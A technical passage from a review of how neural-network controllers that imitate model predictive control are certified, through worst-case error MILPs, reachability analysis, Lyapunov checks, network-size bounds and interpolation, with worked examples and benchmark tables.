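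Loose bounds on the neurons' inputs slow the search. The example neuron's input lies between −0.9 and 1.1. If the designer knew only that it lay between −10 and 10, the first bound would be 4.545 instead of 0.495. The final answer would be the same, but in a large problem the solver would have to explore many more branches. Schwan and colleagues suggest tightening the input bounds with interval arithmetic, zonotopes or linear programs.

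Choosing M requires more care, because a value that is too small makes the answer wrong. In the example, M = 1 is enough. With M = 0.5, the search would silently skip all states below 0.5 and above 1.5 and miss any large error there.

A very large M causes numerical errors. By default, the solver Gurobi accepts a binary variable that is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. If M is 10⁶, a multiplier can then reach 10 while its σ counts as zero, so the constraints no longer enforce the MPC law. Loosening the constraints this way makes the computed maximum too high, but rounding errors elsewhere in the solver can also make it too low. The computed maximum is therefore exact only up to the solver's tolerances.

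Schwan and colleagues compute M by maximising each slack and multiplier in a separate problem. If a problem takes too long to solve, they stop early and use the upper bound found so far, which is still a valid value for M.

### A power converter

Schwan and colleagues tested the method on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The state is a current and a voltage, and the input is the duty cycle, the fraction of each switching period for which the switch is on. The controller sets the duty cycle 10,000 times a second.

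They designed a tube MPC that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1. An error of this size shifts the current by 0.0149 in one step, about 7% of its permitted range. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples of the MPC law. The MILP gave a worst-case error of 0.073, which is below 0.1, so the tube's stability proof applies to the network on the whole feasible set. The network brings the state into a small set around the target, where a linear law can take over.

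This MILP has up to 102 binary variables for the neurons and the clipping, and at least 120 for the MPC's limits over its 20-step horizon. They allow about 7 × 10⁶⁶ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

The network clips its output to between −1 and 1, but a duty cycle cannot be negative. Clipping to between 0 and 1 would fix this without increasing the error.

The same paper studies a second controller, which imitates an ordinary MPC with no built-in tolerance. One layer of this network solves a small quadratic program, and the MILP describes both this program and the MPC by their optimality conditions. The worst-case error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the input range. It occurred at zero current and a voltage of 6.79, close to the upper limit of 7. There was no error budget to compare this error with, so Schwan and colleagues proved stability by checking directly that the MPC's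 optimal cost decreases.

The two errors cannot be used to rank the networks, because the reference laws differ. The hardware test used the controller with the larger error, which took between 22.0 and 27.5 µs of the 100 µs available per step on an inexpensive microcontroller.

### How long the computation takes

In a separate experiment, Schwan and colleagues timed the MILP for ReLU networks of different sizes on a workstation with 32 threads. The time grew exponentially with the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer. It also rose as they increased the MPC horizon from 5 to 20 steps. For small problems, computing the worst-case error was faster than checking stability directly, but for larger ones it was slower.

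They recommend deep networks over wide ones because depth adds more affine pieces per neuron. The timing experiment did not test this advice, since it did not compare networks of equal accuracy.

They also say that the complexity does not depend on the number of states, but this is true only if the number of constraints stays the same. An extra state with an upper and a lower limit adds two inequalities per step, which means 20 more binary variables for a ten-step horizon.

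Fabiani and Goulart report solve times for their six mass-spring-damper systems, which have four to eight states. They ran everything on a laptop and stopped the explicit MPC computation after an hour. The neuron counts include the outputs, which need no binary variables.

| System | Neurons | Explicit MPC | Worst-case error | Time | Error's Lipschitz constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
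| a | 41 | 122 s | 0.002 | 13 s | 0.17 | 8 s |
| b | 42 | 810 s | 0.007 | 225 s | 0.02 | 0.8 s |
| c | 73 | Over 1 hour | 0.283 | 1,179 s | 1.49 | 278 s |
| d | 62 | Over 1 hour | 0.009 | 825 s | 0.04 | 43 s |
| e | 62 | Over 1 hour | 0.007 | 1,083 s | 0.001 | 36 s |
| f | 63 | Over 1 hour | 0.031 | 2,126 s | 0.8 | 1,371 s |

The number of inputs affected the computation time more than the number of states did. System b has the same masses as system a but a second input, and its worst-case error took 17 times as long to compute. Systems d and e both have two inputs but different numbers of states, and their times differ by only about 30%.

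These networks are small, but the reactor's network has 96 hidden neurons and the drone and reactor laws are nonlinear, so the table is a poor guide to how long a comparable certificate would take for the drone or the reactor.

### The Lipschitz constant of the error

The proof of convergence to the origin also needs the error's Lipschitz constant, which Fabiani and Goulart compute with another MILP. It maximises the norm of the difference between the network's gain matrix and the MPC's.

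For a network with k weight matrices, the gain is W_k D_(k−1) W_(k−1) … D_1 W_1, where each D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the neurons' binary variables. Extra variables and inequalities make the products linear, much as they do for a single neuron.

The MPC's gain comes from solving the optimality conditions twice with the same σ, once at x and once at a state one unit further along coordinate i. With σ fixed, the solution is affine in the state, so the difference between the two inputs is column i of the gain matrix. The shifted state may lie in another region, so s ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0 are not imposed there. In the two-variable example, σ = 0 gives u = −0.5 at x = 0.5 and u = −1.5 at x = 1.5. The actual control law gives u = −1 at x = 1.5, but the difference between the two computed inputs, −1, is the correct slope at x = 0.5. The bound M must be large enough for the shifted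 states too.

The error in that example has slopes 0, 0.9 and −0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.9. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two control laws would give an upper bound of 2. Near the origin, the MPC's gain is the fixed matrix K, so the mixed-integer program needs binary variables only for the network.

This computation requires a condition called general position, which limits how many neurons can switch at the same state. The network u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) violates it because both neurons switch at x = 0. The encoding counts both as active there and gives a slope of −2, so the MILP returns 2 instead of the true constant, 1. Almost every ReLU network is in general position, so a tiny change to the weights normally removes the problem.

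Fabiani and Goulart's encoding also leaves out states where a neuron's input lies between −ε and 0, for some small tolerance ε. Because the error is continuous, this barely affects its worst-case value, but the search for the steepest slope would miss any affine piece that lies entirely within such a strip. The four inequalities above include these states.

### Uncertain linear systems

Fabiani and Goulart apply the method to several reference laws for uncertain linear systems. One law selects the minimum-cost input that shrinks the polyhedral Lyapunov function Ψ by the required factor. Its constraints depend on Ψ(x), which is a maximum of linear functions and therefore not affine, so the encoding for linear MPC does not apply directly.

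They split the polytope S into sectors, one for each facet. Within a sector, the same linear function always attains the maximum, so the problem becomes an ordinary quadratic program. This proves that the control law is continuous and piecewise affine. The MILP contains the optimality conditions for all the sectors and uses additional binary variables to select the sector containing x. Since each sector's program has constraints for every facet, the number of binary variables grows at least quadratically with the number of facets.

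On ten examples with two states and one input, the MILP took between 76 and 164 seconds on a laptop. The slowest example had 30 facets. Each network's worst-case error was at most one eleventh of its error budget. The networks had only two hidden layers of two to four neurons, so most of the binary variables came from the reference laws.

### Laws that are not piecewise affine

The MILP requires a reference law that linear constraints and binary variables can describe. Schwan and colleagues show that a continuous piecewise-affine function given region by region also qualifies, with one binary variable per region. They mention hybrid systems, which switch between affine models, as an application of this encoding.

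This mixed-integer formulation does not cover nonlinear MPC, whose optimality conditions contain nonlinear functions of the state and the plan. A plan can also satisfy those conditions without being optimal.

*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) replaces the MILP with a general search that only needs to evaluate the reference law at chosen states. The algorithm trains a network to minimise the largest error over the samples, then searches the whole domain for the state with the largest error. It adds that state to the samples and repeats until the error is small enough or the computing budget runs out. Fabiani and Goulart likewise suggest retraining with the worst state their MILP finds.

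The largest error is not a smooth function of the weights, which makes it hard to minimise, so Bemporad replaces it with

(1/γ) log Σ (exp(γe_k) + exp(−γe_k)),

where e_k is the error at sample k. For N samples, this exceeds the largest |e_k| by at most ln(2N)/γ. With 1,000 samples and γ = 1,000, the difference is at most 0.0076.

The final error bound is guaranteed only if the search finds the true maximum. Bemporad proves that the DIRECT search algorithm, which keeps subdividing the domain, comes within any chosen tolerance of the maximum after enough evaluations if both laws are Lipschitz. The proof does not give the number of evaluations needed. It uses the fact that the search eventually tests a state within tolerance/(L_κ + L_NN) of the worst one. For the reactor, a tolerance of 0.04 gives a distance of 0.0060, the same as the covering radius of the sample-based certificate. The search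 may find the worst state much sooner, but proving that no worse state exists could take about as many evaluations as that certificate.

Bemporad also computes error bounds that vary with the state. He fits a positive function to the errors at the samples, then multiplies it by the largest ratio of true error to fitted value over the domain. A bound that shrinks towards the origin gives a smaller ultimate bound than a uniform one, but the multiplier also comes from a global search, so the same condition applies.

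## Certifying the closed loop by reachability or a Lyapunov function

A designer can also check the closed loop directly, rather than bound the approximation error and then work out what that bound implies for the loop. Reachability analysis computes sets that contain every state the loop can occupy at each time. A Lyapunov check proves that a positive function of the state falls at every step. Both methods analyse the network together with the plant, the physical system it controls, and neither needs an error budget.

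### From one output to a trajectory

At each step k, reachability analysis starts with a set X_k that contains every possible state. It encloses the network's outputs over X_k, then passes the states and outputs through the plant model to get X_(k+1). As long as neither operation leaves out a possible state, the sets contain every trajectory.

Knowing the controller's exact output range is not enough to compute a tight reachable set. Take x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1u with u = −x, starting from [−1, 1]. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.8x, so the true next set is [−0.8, 0.8]. A program that stores only the output range, [−1, 1], has to allow x = 1 together with u = 1, which gives x⁺ = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. By symmetry, its next set is [−1, 1] again. The computed set therefore never shrinks, although the true set is about [−0.11, 0.11] after ten steps.

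Treating the input as independent of the state overestimates the reachable set much more when the plant is unstable. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x, it multiplies the set's radius by 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 at each step, while the true factor is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Starting from ±1, the computed set after five steps is ±24.8 and the true set is ±0.031.

Suppose the program instead encloses the network by a line and an interval, −0.7x + [−ε, ε]. The two terms in x now combine to 0.5x, and the radius follows

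r_(k+1) = 0.5r_k + ε.

This is the same recursion as for a network with approximation error ε, and the accumulated enclosure error never exceeds 2ε. If the loop does not contract, the error has no such limit. With ε = 0.01, fifty steps add 0.5 to the radius if the loop preserves distances, and 11.6 if it stretches them by 10% per step.

With several state variables, the shape of the stored set matters too. Suppose the true set is a square that rotates by 45° at each step without changing size. A program that stores only axis-aligned boxes must enclose its rotated box in a new one at each step, and each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

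### Storing sets as polynomials

A Taylor model avoids most of this growth. It describes the current state as p(s) + I, where s is the initial state, p is a polynomial and I is a small interval. In the first example, the state after one step is 0.8s with no interval, because the program can substitute u = −x before it computes any range. Whatever the polynomial cannot express goes into I, which is a box and can grow like the box around the turning square.

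A zonotope represents a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that ranges from −1 to 1. Linear maps can be applied exactly to the centre and vectors, so rotating a square does not enlarge it. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of factors, so they can describe curved sets such as the pairs (x, x²) for x in [−1, 1]. Each new enclosure error is added with its own factor, so later steps transform it along with the rest of the set. The number of factors grows as a result, and the program must occasionally merge some of them, which adds more error.

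Higher-degree terms reduce the error in approximating a ReLU neuron when its input range includes the bend at zero. On [−1, 1], the best straight line for max(0, x) is 0.5x + 0.25, with an error of up to 0.25. The quadratic 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625 has an error of at most 0.0625.

Semidefinite methods describe the neurons by quadratic inequalities, as LipSDP does, and bound how far the next state can lie in a chosen direction. The inequalities preserve the dependence of the control input on the state, which an output range discards, but each direction requires a separate optimisation.

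### A polynomial in place of the reference law

The state of many plants changes continuously, but the controller reads it only at fixed intervals and holds the control input constant in between. The computed sets must also cover the time between readings, because a trajectory can cross a limit and return before the next reading. Tools for this existed before neural controllers. One of them, Flow*, encloses the solutions of differential equations in Taylor models, but the controller must be in polynomial form.

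Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, supply that form by replacing the network with a Bernstein polynomial. For one state t scaled to [0, 1], the polynomial of degree d is

B(t) = Σ κ_NN(k/d) · C(d,k) · t^k (1 − t)^(d−k), with k running from 0 to d.

A Bernstein polynomial B of degree d approximates the network using its values at d + 1 evenly spaced points. It needs no derivatives, so it works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons and for mixtures of them. At each control step, the program draws a box around the current set, computes a new B on that box, bounds its error by some ε, and passes B + [−ε, ε] to Flow*.

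The bound ε must hold at every state in the box, so it is a uniform-norm guarantee, but it does not need a reference law. The polynomial replaces that law for a single step and does not have to stabilise the system.

Huang and colleagues give two ways to compute ε from a Lipschitz constant L of the network. The first needs no samples:

ε = (L/2) · w · √(1/d_1 + … + 1/d_n),

where w is the longest side of the box and d_j is the degree in state j. The second divides the box into cells, measures the difference between network and polynomial at each cell's centre, and adds L times the cell's diagonal. This is the sample-based certificate with half a diagonal as the covering radius and L as the constant of both functions.

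For max(0, x) on [−1, 1] and degree 2, the polynomial is (x + 1)²/4 and its largest error is 0.25, at x = 0. The first formula gives 0.71. The second, with 100 cells, gives 0.245 + 0.02 = 0.265.

For the second bound, Huang and colleagues assume that the Bernstein polynomial never has a larger Lipschitz constant than the network, which is false for more than one state. On the unit square, the function ‖x‖ has constant 1 in the Euclidean norm, but its polynomial of degree 1 in each coordinate is x₁ + x₂ − (2 − √2)x₁x₂. The gradient of this polynomial at the origin is (1, 1), which has norm √2. For n states the polynomial's constant is at most √n · L, so multiplying the diagonal term by (1 + √n)/2 repairs the bound. That factor is 1.21 for two states and 1.5 for four. The mistake probably did not change the published results, because L is computed as a product of layer constants, which usually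 overestimates the network's true constant by more than this factor.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of states, as it did for the sample-based certificate. Keeping the diagonal term below δ requires L · w · √n/δ cells along each side of length w. With L = 10, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 20,000 cells for two states and 1.6 billion for four. The boxes are much smaller than the whole domain, though, and each cell requires only evaluating the network and the polynomial, not solving an MPC problem.

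### Six benchmarks

In one test, a network with both ReLU and tanh neurons had to steer a two-state nonlinear system from a small box into a goal set within 35 control steps. Interval enclosures of the network's output diverged within 25 steps. The polynomial enclosure stayed tight enough to prove that every trajectory reaches the goal, and the computation took about ten minutes.

Huang and colleagues compared their tool with Verisig and a version of Sherlock extended to closed loops, using six systems with four networks each. This version of Sherlock handles only ReLU networks, while Verisig rewrites sigmoid and tanh neurons as differential equations. The table shows how many proofs each tool completed.

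| Neurons | ReachNN | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| Sigmoid or tanh | 6 of 12 | – | 6 of 12 |
| Mixed | 4 of 6 | – | – |

ReachNN's generality makes it slower. It took 7 to 457 times as long as Sherlock on the ReLU networks, and its slowest proof took 2.8 hours.

Most of that time is spent bounding an error that may be tiny. On the initial box of one benchmark, the sampled difference between a ReLU network and its polynomial was about 10⁻¹², presumably because the network is affine there and the polynomial reproduces affine functions exactly. The proof used a bound of 0.009, and almost all of it came from the diagonal term. For the sigmoid network on the same system, the sampled difference was about 10⁻⁴ and the bound was 0.020.

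A loose error bound can also grow at each step, because a larger ε makes the next set larger, which makes the next ε larger. For the scalar loop with u = −0.7x and a set of radius r, the first formula gives ε = 0.7r/√d, although the true error is zero for both d = 1 and d = 4. With d = 1, the next radius is 0.5r + 0.7r = 1.2r, and the sets grow without limit. With d = 4, the next radius is 0.85r, and the sets shrink.

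In Huang and colleagues' test on a pendulum on a cart, the error bound became useless by the tenth step for a network whose computed Lipschitz constant was 874.5. They trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the constant, and reduced it to 14.7. The reachable sets then stayed much tighter, but the resulting proof covers only the second network. Because the system has four states, the lower constant reduces the number of cells needed for the same precision by a factor of (874.5/14.7)⁴ ≈ 12.5 million.

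The tools have improved since. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural-network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) notes better verification results than the year before, and speed-ups of up to ten times for returning tools. JuliaReach achieved such a speed-up on an oscillating cart with a rotating weight and a ReLU controller, and NNV achieved one on the same system with two mixed-activation controllers. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks.

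### What a finite horizon proves

A reachable set up to step N proves that no trajectory from the initial set enters a forbidden region before step N, but it proves nothing about later steps. In all six of Huang and colleagues' benchmarks, the goal lies outside the initial set, so proving that trajectories reach the goal does not prove that they stay there.

Invariance follows if some later set X_k lies inside X_0, because the same computation applies again from step k and the trajectories stay in the union of X_0, …, X_(k−1) forever. To prove convergence, the program must also show that the sets return to smaller and smaller regions. A fixed enclosure error prevents this. In the scalar loop, the radii never fall below 2ε, the ultimate bound for a uniform error of size ε.

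The size of the initial set is also a limitation. In the four-state benchmark, the initial box is 0.02 wide in three coordinates and 0.03 in the fourth. Covering [−1, 1]⁴ would take about 67 million boxes of that size. Sherlock needed 33 seconds for one box, so the whole domain would take about 70 years on the same desktop. Larger boxes reduce the count but loosen the enclosures. Reachability is therefore better suited to tasks with a narrow range of starting states, such as a docking manoeuvre, than to a proof for the whole operating region.

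### Checking the decrease of a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov check covers only one time step, but from every state in a region. Suppose V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and V(x⁺) < V(x) at every nonzero state x in one of its sublevel sets, where x⁺ is the next state. Trajectories that start in that set then stay in it, and if V and the loop are continuous, they converge to the origin.

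For linear MPC, a natural choice of V is the optimal cost J*(x). In the scalar example x⁺ = 1.2x + u with stage cost 0.56x² + u², the optimal law is −0.7x and J*(x) = 1.4x². Under a network with u = −0.7x + e, the cost falls exactly when |0.5x + e| < |x|. For positive x this means

−1.5x < e < 0.5x.

At x = 1, the network's error can be almost 1.5 in one direction, but a uniform bound must use the smaller limit, 0.5, in both directions. Near the origin, the condition is stricter than a uniform bound. At x = 0.1, an error of 0.05 violates the condition.

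Schwan and colleagues turn this check into an optimisation problem for linear plants with limits on states and inputs. Let u = κ_NN(x), and let J_u(x) be the lowest cost of any plan that starts with u. Their condition is

J_u(x) − J*(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ε‖x‖²,

where ℓ is the cost of a single step and ε is a small positive number. In words, following the network for one step may raise the total cost by less than that step itself costs. Removing the first step from the plan leaves a plan for the next state, and the usual MPC terminal law extends it by one step without raising its cost. This gives

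J*(x⁺) ≤ J_u(x) − ℓ(x, u) ≤ J*(x) − ε‖x‖².

In the scalar example, J_u(x) − J*(x) = 2.4e². At x = 1, e = 0.5 and ε = 0, both sides equal 0.6, which matches the limit above.

A solver tests the condition at all states together by minimising J*(x) + ℓ(x, u) − J_u(x) − ε‖x‖² over x. The first term needs no special treatment, because this minimisation already selects the plan with the smallest value. The third term is subtracted, so without further constraints the solver would select the plan with the largest value. Schwan and colleagues therefore add the optimality conditions for J_u, using the same multipliers and binary variables that describe an MPC law in a MILP. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program whose objective subtracts one convex function from another, so the solver has to branch on continuous variables as well as binary ones.

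They also give a second version, which compares J*(x⁺) with J*(x) directly. It accepts every network that the first version accepts, and possibly more, because it computes a new plan from the next state. It took longer to solve in their timing tests.

In the first version, if the network's control input at x leads to a state from which no plan can meet the limits, J_u(x) does not exist, and the solver skips x instead of reporting it. Schwan and colleagues' theorem assumes that the region contains no such x, and that assumption needs a separate check.

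The loop may be stable even if the check fails, because the optimal cost of the MPC may be the wrong Lyapunov function for the network.

### The neighbourhood of the origin

The decrease V(x) − V(x⁺) is zero at the origin and very small nearby, so even a slightly loose bound is enough to make the proof fail there. For example, the loop ẋ = −x with V = x² has the decrease condition V̇ = −2x² < 0. On [−1, 1], the function −2x² has Lipschitz constant 4, so evaluating it at s proves the condition on an interval of half-width r only if 4r < 2s². At s = 0.01, r must be below 0.00005, and covering [0.01, 1] takes about a hundred intervals. With four states, the number of boxes would be roughly the fourth power of that, around 10⁸.

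Second derivatives help a great deal. If the program also uses the exact slope at s and a bound of 4 on the second derivative, the condition becomes −2s² + 4sr + 2r² < 0, which holds for r up to 0.41s. The intervals can then grow in proportion to their distance from the origin, so six of them cover the range from 0.01 to 1.

Wei and colleagues build their verifier on this idea. They derive bounds on the second and third derivatives of Lipschitz-limited networks. They need the third derivatives because V̇ already contains the gradient of V. A branch-and-bound program then checks many boxes at once on a GPU. The earlier solver dReal bounds only function values and runs on CPUs.

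Finitely many such boxes cannot reach the origin, so Wei and colleagues leave out a ball of radius μ around it and require V to decrease everywhere else. The state then ends up in the smallest level set that contains the ball. If V lies between ‖x‖² and 4‖x‖², for example, that set extends at most 2μ from the origin. For a discrete-time loop, the designer would also have to show that one step from inside the ball cannot take the state outside the level set.

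Schwan and colleagues include the origin, requiring κ_NN(0) = 0 and using a margin ε‖x‖² that shrinks as fast as V does. The objective is then zero at x = 0, so its minimum is at best zero, and a solver's tolerance can hide a violation close to the origin. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver might not detect that the cost rises by x² instead of falling where |x| < 0.001. Switching to a proven linear law near the origin avoids the problem, as it did for the uniform-error route.

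### Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together

When no MPC cost is available, or when it is the wrong function for the network, a designer can train a second network to serve as V. Wei and colleagues start both networks from the solution of a linear control problem. They then penalise every sampled state at which V is not positive or does not fall, and raise V at the edge of the domain so that a larger level set fits inside. The final proof comes from the verifier and does not rely on sampling. They tested the method on six systems, including a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor in a vertical plane. The last normally has six state variables, only half as many as a full quadrotor.

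Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) also learn the plant model in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*. Their controller is only a linear law followed by a smooth saturation. A solver searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. It either proves that none exists or returns a candidate, which they add to the training data for the next attempt. Schwan and colleagues point out that such loops can be slow and may never end.

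Zhou and colleagues use the sample-based certificate to bound the difference between the learned model and the real plant, putting the plant in place of the reference law and the learned model in place of the network. Multiplying this bound by a bound on the gradient of V bounds the effect of the difference on V̇. If V̇ < −β for the learned model, and β is larger than the bound on that effect, then V also decreases for the real plant. The proof depends on an assumed Lipschitz constant for the plant.

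As printed, the condition V̇ < −β must hold at every state except the origin, which is impossible for a smooth V because V̇ approaches zero near the origin. The solver's version excludes a small ball around the origin, whose size depends on the quality of the model. With V̇ = −2x² and β = 0.02, the condition fails for |x| ≤ 0.1. Halving this radius requires a β four times smaller and, if the sampling distance dominates the error, samples four times closer together. Because the samples must cover states and inputs jointly, a pendulum with two states and one input would need 64 times as many.

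### A different plant

A network can pass a closed-loop check even if it fails a uniform error bound, as the double-integrator test showed, because the closed-loop check counts only harmful errors. But the proof depends on the plant model, so if a motor turns out to be weaker or a load heavier than assumed, the designer has to repeat the whole computation, including the analysis of the network.

A bound on κ_NN − κ does not depend on the plant, so the network's weights need no new analysis if the plant changes. Suppose a network has a certified error of 0.18 against −0.7x, and the true plant is x⁺ = 1.3x + u instead of 1.2x + u. The reference loop becomes x⁺ = 0.6x, and the error budget on [−1, 1] falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is still above 0.18. The ultimate bound rises from 0.36 to 0.45. Only the proof for the reference law has to change, and for a simple law that may take a few lines.

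The closed-loop proof can also allow for some variation in the plant. In the scalar example, requiring the decrease for every plant coefficient between 1.1 and 1.3 narrows the permitted error at positive x from (−1.5x, 0.5x) to (−1.4x, 0.4x). Wei and colleagues similarly account for an unknown disturbance, whose size may depend on the state, by adding its worst effect on V̇ to the condition before they verify it.

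*Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (Talukder and Kumar, 2021) allows the plant's parameters to change over time within known bounds. Like Gu and Kumar's quadcopter controller, Talukder and Kumar's controller adds a network with a limited Lipschitz constant to a conventional law, here Kx. They search jointly for the gain K, the Lipschitz limit, and a set of starting states that is safe for every network within that limit and every permitted parameter change. A retrained network therefore needs no new stability proof if it stays within the Lipschitz limit. The method assumes that the equilibrium is the same for all parameter values. A drone that picks up a parcel violates this assumption because it needs more thrust to hover.

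## Error bounds by construction and by random testing

The certificates described so far come from analysing a controller after training. A designer can instead choose an approximation method with a known error bound, or train the network to reduce its largest error. Random testing requires neither a special method nor an analysis of the network, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

### How large a network is large enough

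Li and You give a formula for a network size that is certain to be sufficient for a linear MPC law. Let n be the number of states, m the number of inputs, R the radius of the region in which the controller operates, and ε the tolerated uniform error. Let s be the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from the origin to the boundary of the input set, which is 1 for a single input between −1 and 1. If two positive whole numbers p and q satisfy

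p²q² log₃(p + 2) ≥ (524 √(nm) · s · R · L_κ/ε)ⁿ,

then some ReLU network of width m · 3^(n+3) · max(n⌊p^(1/n)⌋, p + 2) and depth 11q + 19 + 2n stays within ε of the MPC law throughout the region and respects the input limits. The formula applies as long as ε is small enough for the closed-loop proof.

Their example is a double integrator whose exact MPC law has only 115 affine pieces. With R = 10.95, L_κ = 1.412 and ε = 0.0078, the right-hand side is about 2.16 × 10¹², and for q = 200 the smallest possible p is 2,740. The resulting network has a width of about 666,000, a depth of 2,223 and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ weights and biases, which would take up about four million gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

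The formula is this pessimistic because it uses only the Lipschitz constant to describe the law's shape, so the network has to be large enough to approximate the most irregular function with that constant. This MPC law is much simpler, and in 72% of the region it holds the input at one of its limits. The required network size also grows quickly with the number of states, n. At a fixed width, halving ε multiplies q by 2^(n/2), which is 2 for two states and 64 for twelve.

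As with other existence theorems, training might not find suitable weights, even in a network of the prescribed size. Li and You therefore did not use the formula for their controller. They trained a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons each (177 parameters) to minimise a smooth version of its largest error. Solving a MILP then proved that the network's output stays within 0.0000143 of its training target.

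The target was the MPC law with its output kept 0.000891 inside the input limits, so that a small error could not push the network's output past them. Adding this margin to the proved error against the target gives a proved error of 0.000905 against the MPC law itself, 98% of which comes from the margin. Li and You suggest clipping the network's output in future work, which would make the margin unnecessary.

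Li and You also improve the proof that turns the error into an ultimate bound. Fabiani and Goulart use one Lipschitz constant for the MPC's optimal cost, while Li and You use a bound on its slope that is proportional to the distance from the origin. This makes the radius of the region where the state ends up proportional to ε instead of √ε. For the 177-parameter network, the new proof gives a guarantee that the cost falls to 0.63, compared with 4.37 for the old one.

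### An error bound that varies with the state

Stability can be proved with larger errors far from the origin than close to it, so Li and You also derive a network size for an error bound that varies with the state. This bound is c‖x‖ for a constant c, but never less than ε_min or more than ε_max.

They keep the error within the tolerance at each x by taking a network with a uniform error of ε_max and multiplying its output by β(x), the tolerance at x divided by ε_max. The network then has to approximate κ(x)/β(x), which is very steep near the origin because β is small there. To compensate, they stretch the network's input space near the origin until the target's Lipschitz constant is again no larger than L_κ.

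The stretching enlarges the region that the network has to cover, but only slowly. In the size formula, R/ε_min becomes

R/ε_max + (1 + 2 ln(ε_max/ε_min))/c,

so a smaller ε_min raises the base of the power only logarithmically.

The reduction is enormous but doesn't make the network practical. Li and You consider a chain of masses with twelve states and three inputs, with guaranteed convergence to within 0.001 of the origin. The right-hand side of the formula falls from about 10¹⁰⁴ to 10⁷⁷, but the product pq must still exceed 10³⁷.

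The scaling does help in training. Li and You trained two networks of 77,187 parameters for this target, one with the scaling and one without. In simulation, the scaled network brought the masses to rest about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ from the origin, and the unscaled one about 9 × 10⁻⁴. However, the scaled network exceeded its tolerance at 0.6% of 300,000 test states, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

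In *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025) use a similar size formula for linear systems with disturbances. They too found the prescribed networks too large to train and used much smaller ones.

| Example | States | Prescribed network | Trained network | Largest error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and You | 2 | Width 666,000, depth 2,223 | Width 8, three hidden layers | At most 0.0009, proved |
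| Ganguly and colleagues, first system | 2 | Width 64, depth 8,721,411 | Width 64, depth 4 | 0.09, found by testing |
| Ganguly and colleagues, second system | 4 | Width 256, depth 1,735,359 | Width 256, depth 6 | 0.0856, found by testing |

The depths that Ganguly and colleagues prescribe do not follow from their theorem, which requires a width of at least 3^(n+4) · n, or 1,458 for two states and 26,244 for four. The error of 0.0856 is also large relative to the input range in that example, which is only −0.2 to 0.2.

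### Look-up tables and quasi-interpolation

The simplest controller with a built-in error bound is a look-up table that applies the label of the nearest sample. Its error is at most L_κδ, the smallest bound that the samples and L_κ allow. For the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues, a table would therefore need only about 130,000 samples.

The network's only advantages over the table are its smaller size (nine kilobytes, compared with about half a megabyte) and its smoother output, since the table's output jumps between neighbouring cells. The table's guarantee depends on the same estimates of L_κ and the domain as the network's.

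Quasi-interpolation gives a smooth controller by blending nearby labels. Ganguly and colleagues use the formula

κ̂(x) = D^(−n/2) Σ κ(x_i) ψ((x − x_i)/(h√D)),

where the x_i are the points of a grid with spacing h, ψ is a rapidly decaying bump and D sets its width. The weights are explicit, so there is nothing to train. The method still assumes a Lipschitz constant for the reference law, and they consider it practical for up to five states.

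Their error estimate is

C L_κ h√D + two smaller terms,

with C = 1/7 for the bump in their example. One of the smaller terms comes from using a finite D and the other from leaving out distant samples. For two states, D = 2, a target error of 0.03 and a "rough, and conservative" estimate of L_κ = 2.5, they allow 0.01 for each term. This gives h ≈ 0.02 and a grid of 151² = 22,801 points, 700 of which turned out to be infeasible.

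The estimate cannot hold for every law with that Lipschitz constant. The earlier example L_κ r(x), where r(x) is the distance to the nearest grid point, has a label of zero at every grid point, so κ̂ is zero everywhere. The error at the centre of a cell is then L_κh/√2 ≈ 0.035, which exceeds the guaranteed 0.03. The estimate gives only about 0.01 for this law, because the two smaller terms are negligible.

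Bounding the sum directly gives C ≈ 1 instead of 1/7, and an error bound of about 0.07 on the same grid. Ganguly and colleagues' plot shows errors within 0.03, which is plausible because their MPC law is much more regular than the counterexample. But Lipschitz continuity alone does not prove that bound. A look-up table with h ≈ 0.017, or about 32,000 points, would guarantee it.

### Kernel interpolation

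A designer who can prove that the control law is smooth can use many fewer samples. Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, use a kernel k(x, x′), a function that equals 1 when two states coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Weighted sums of kernel functions centred at different states, together with the limits of such sums, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function in this space has a norm ‖·‖_k, which is larger if the function takes larger values or varies faster.

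Kernel interpolation selects the function κ̂ with the smallest norm that passes through all the samples. If the reference law belongs to the RKHS, then

|κ(x) − κ̂(x)| ≤ P(x) √(‖κ‖_k² − ‖κ̂‖_k²).

The power function P depends only on the kernel and the sample positions. It is zero at each sample and grows between them. A bound on ‖κ‖_k therefore serves the same purpose as the Lipschitz constant.

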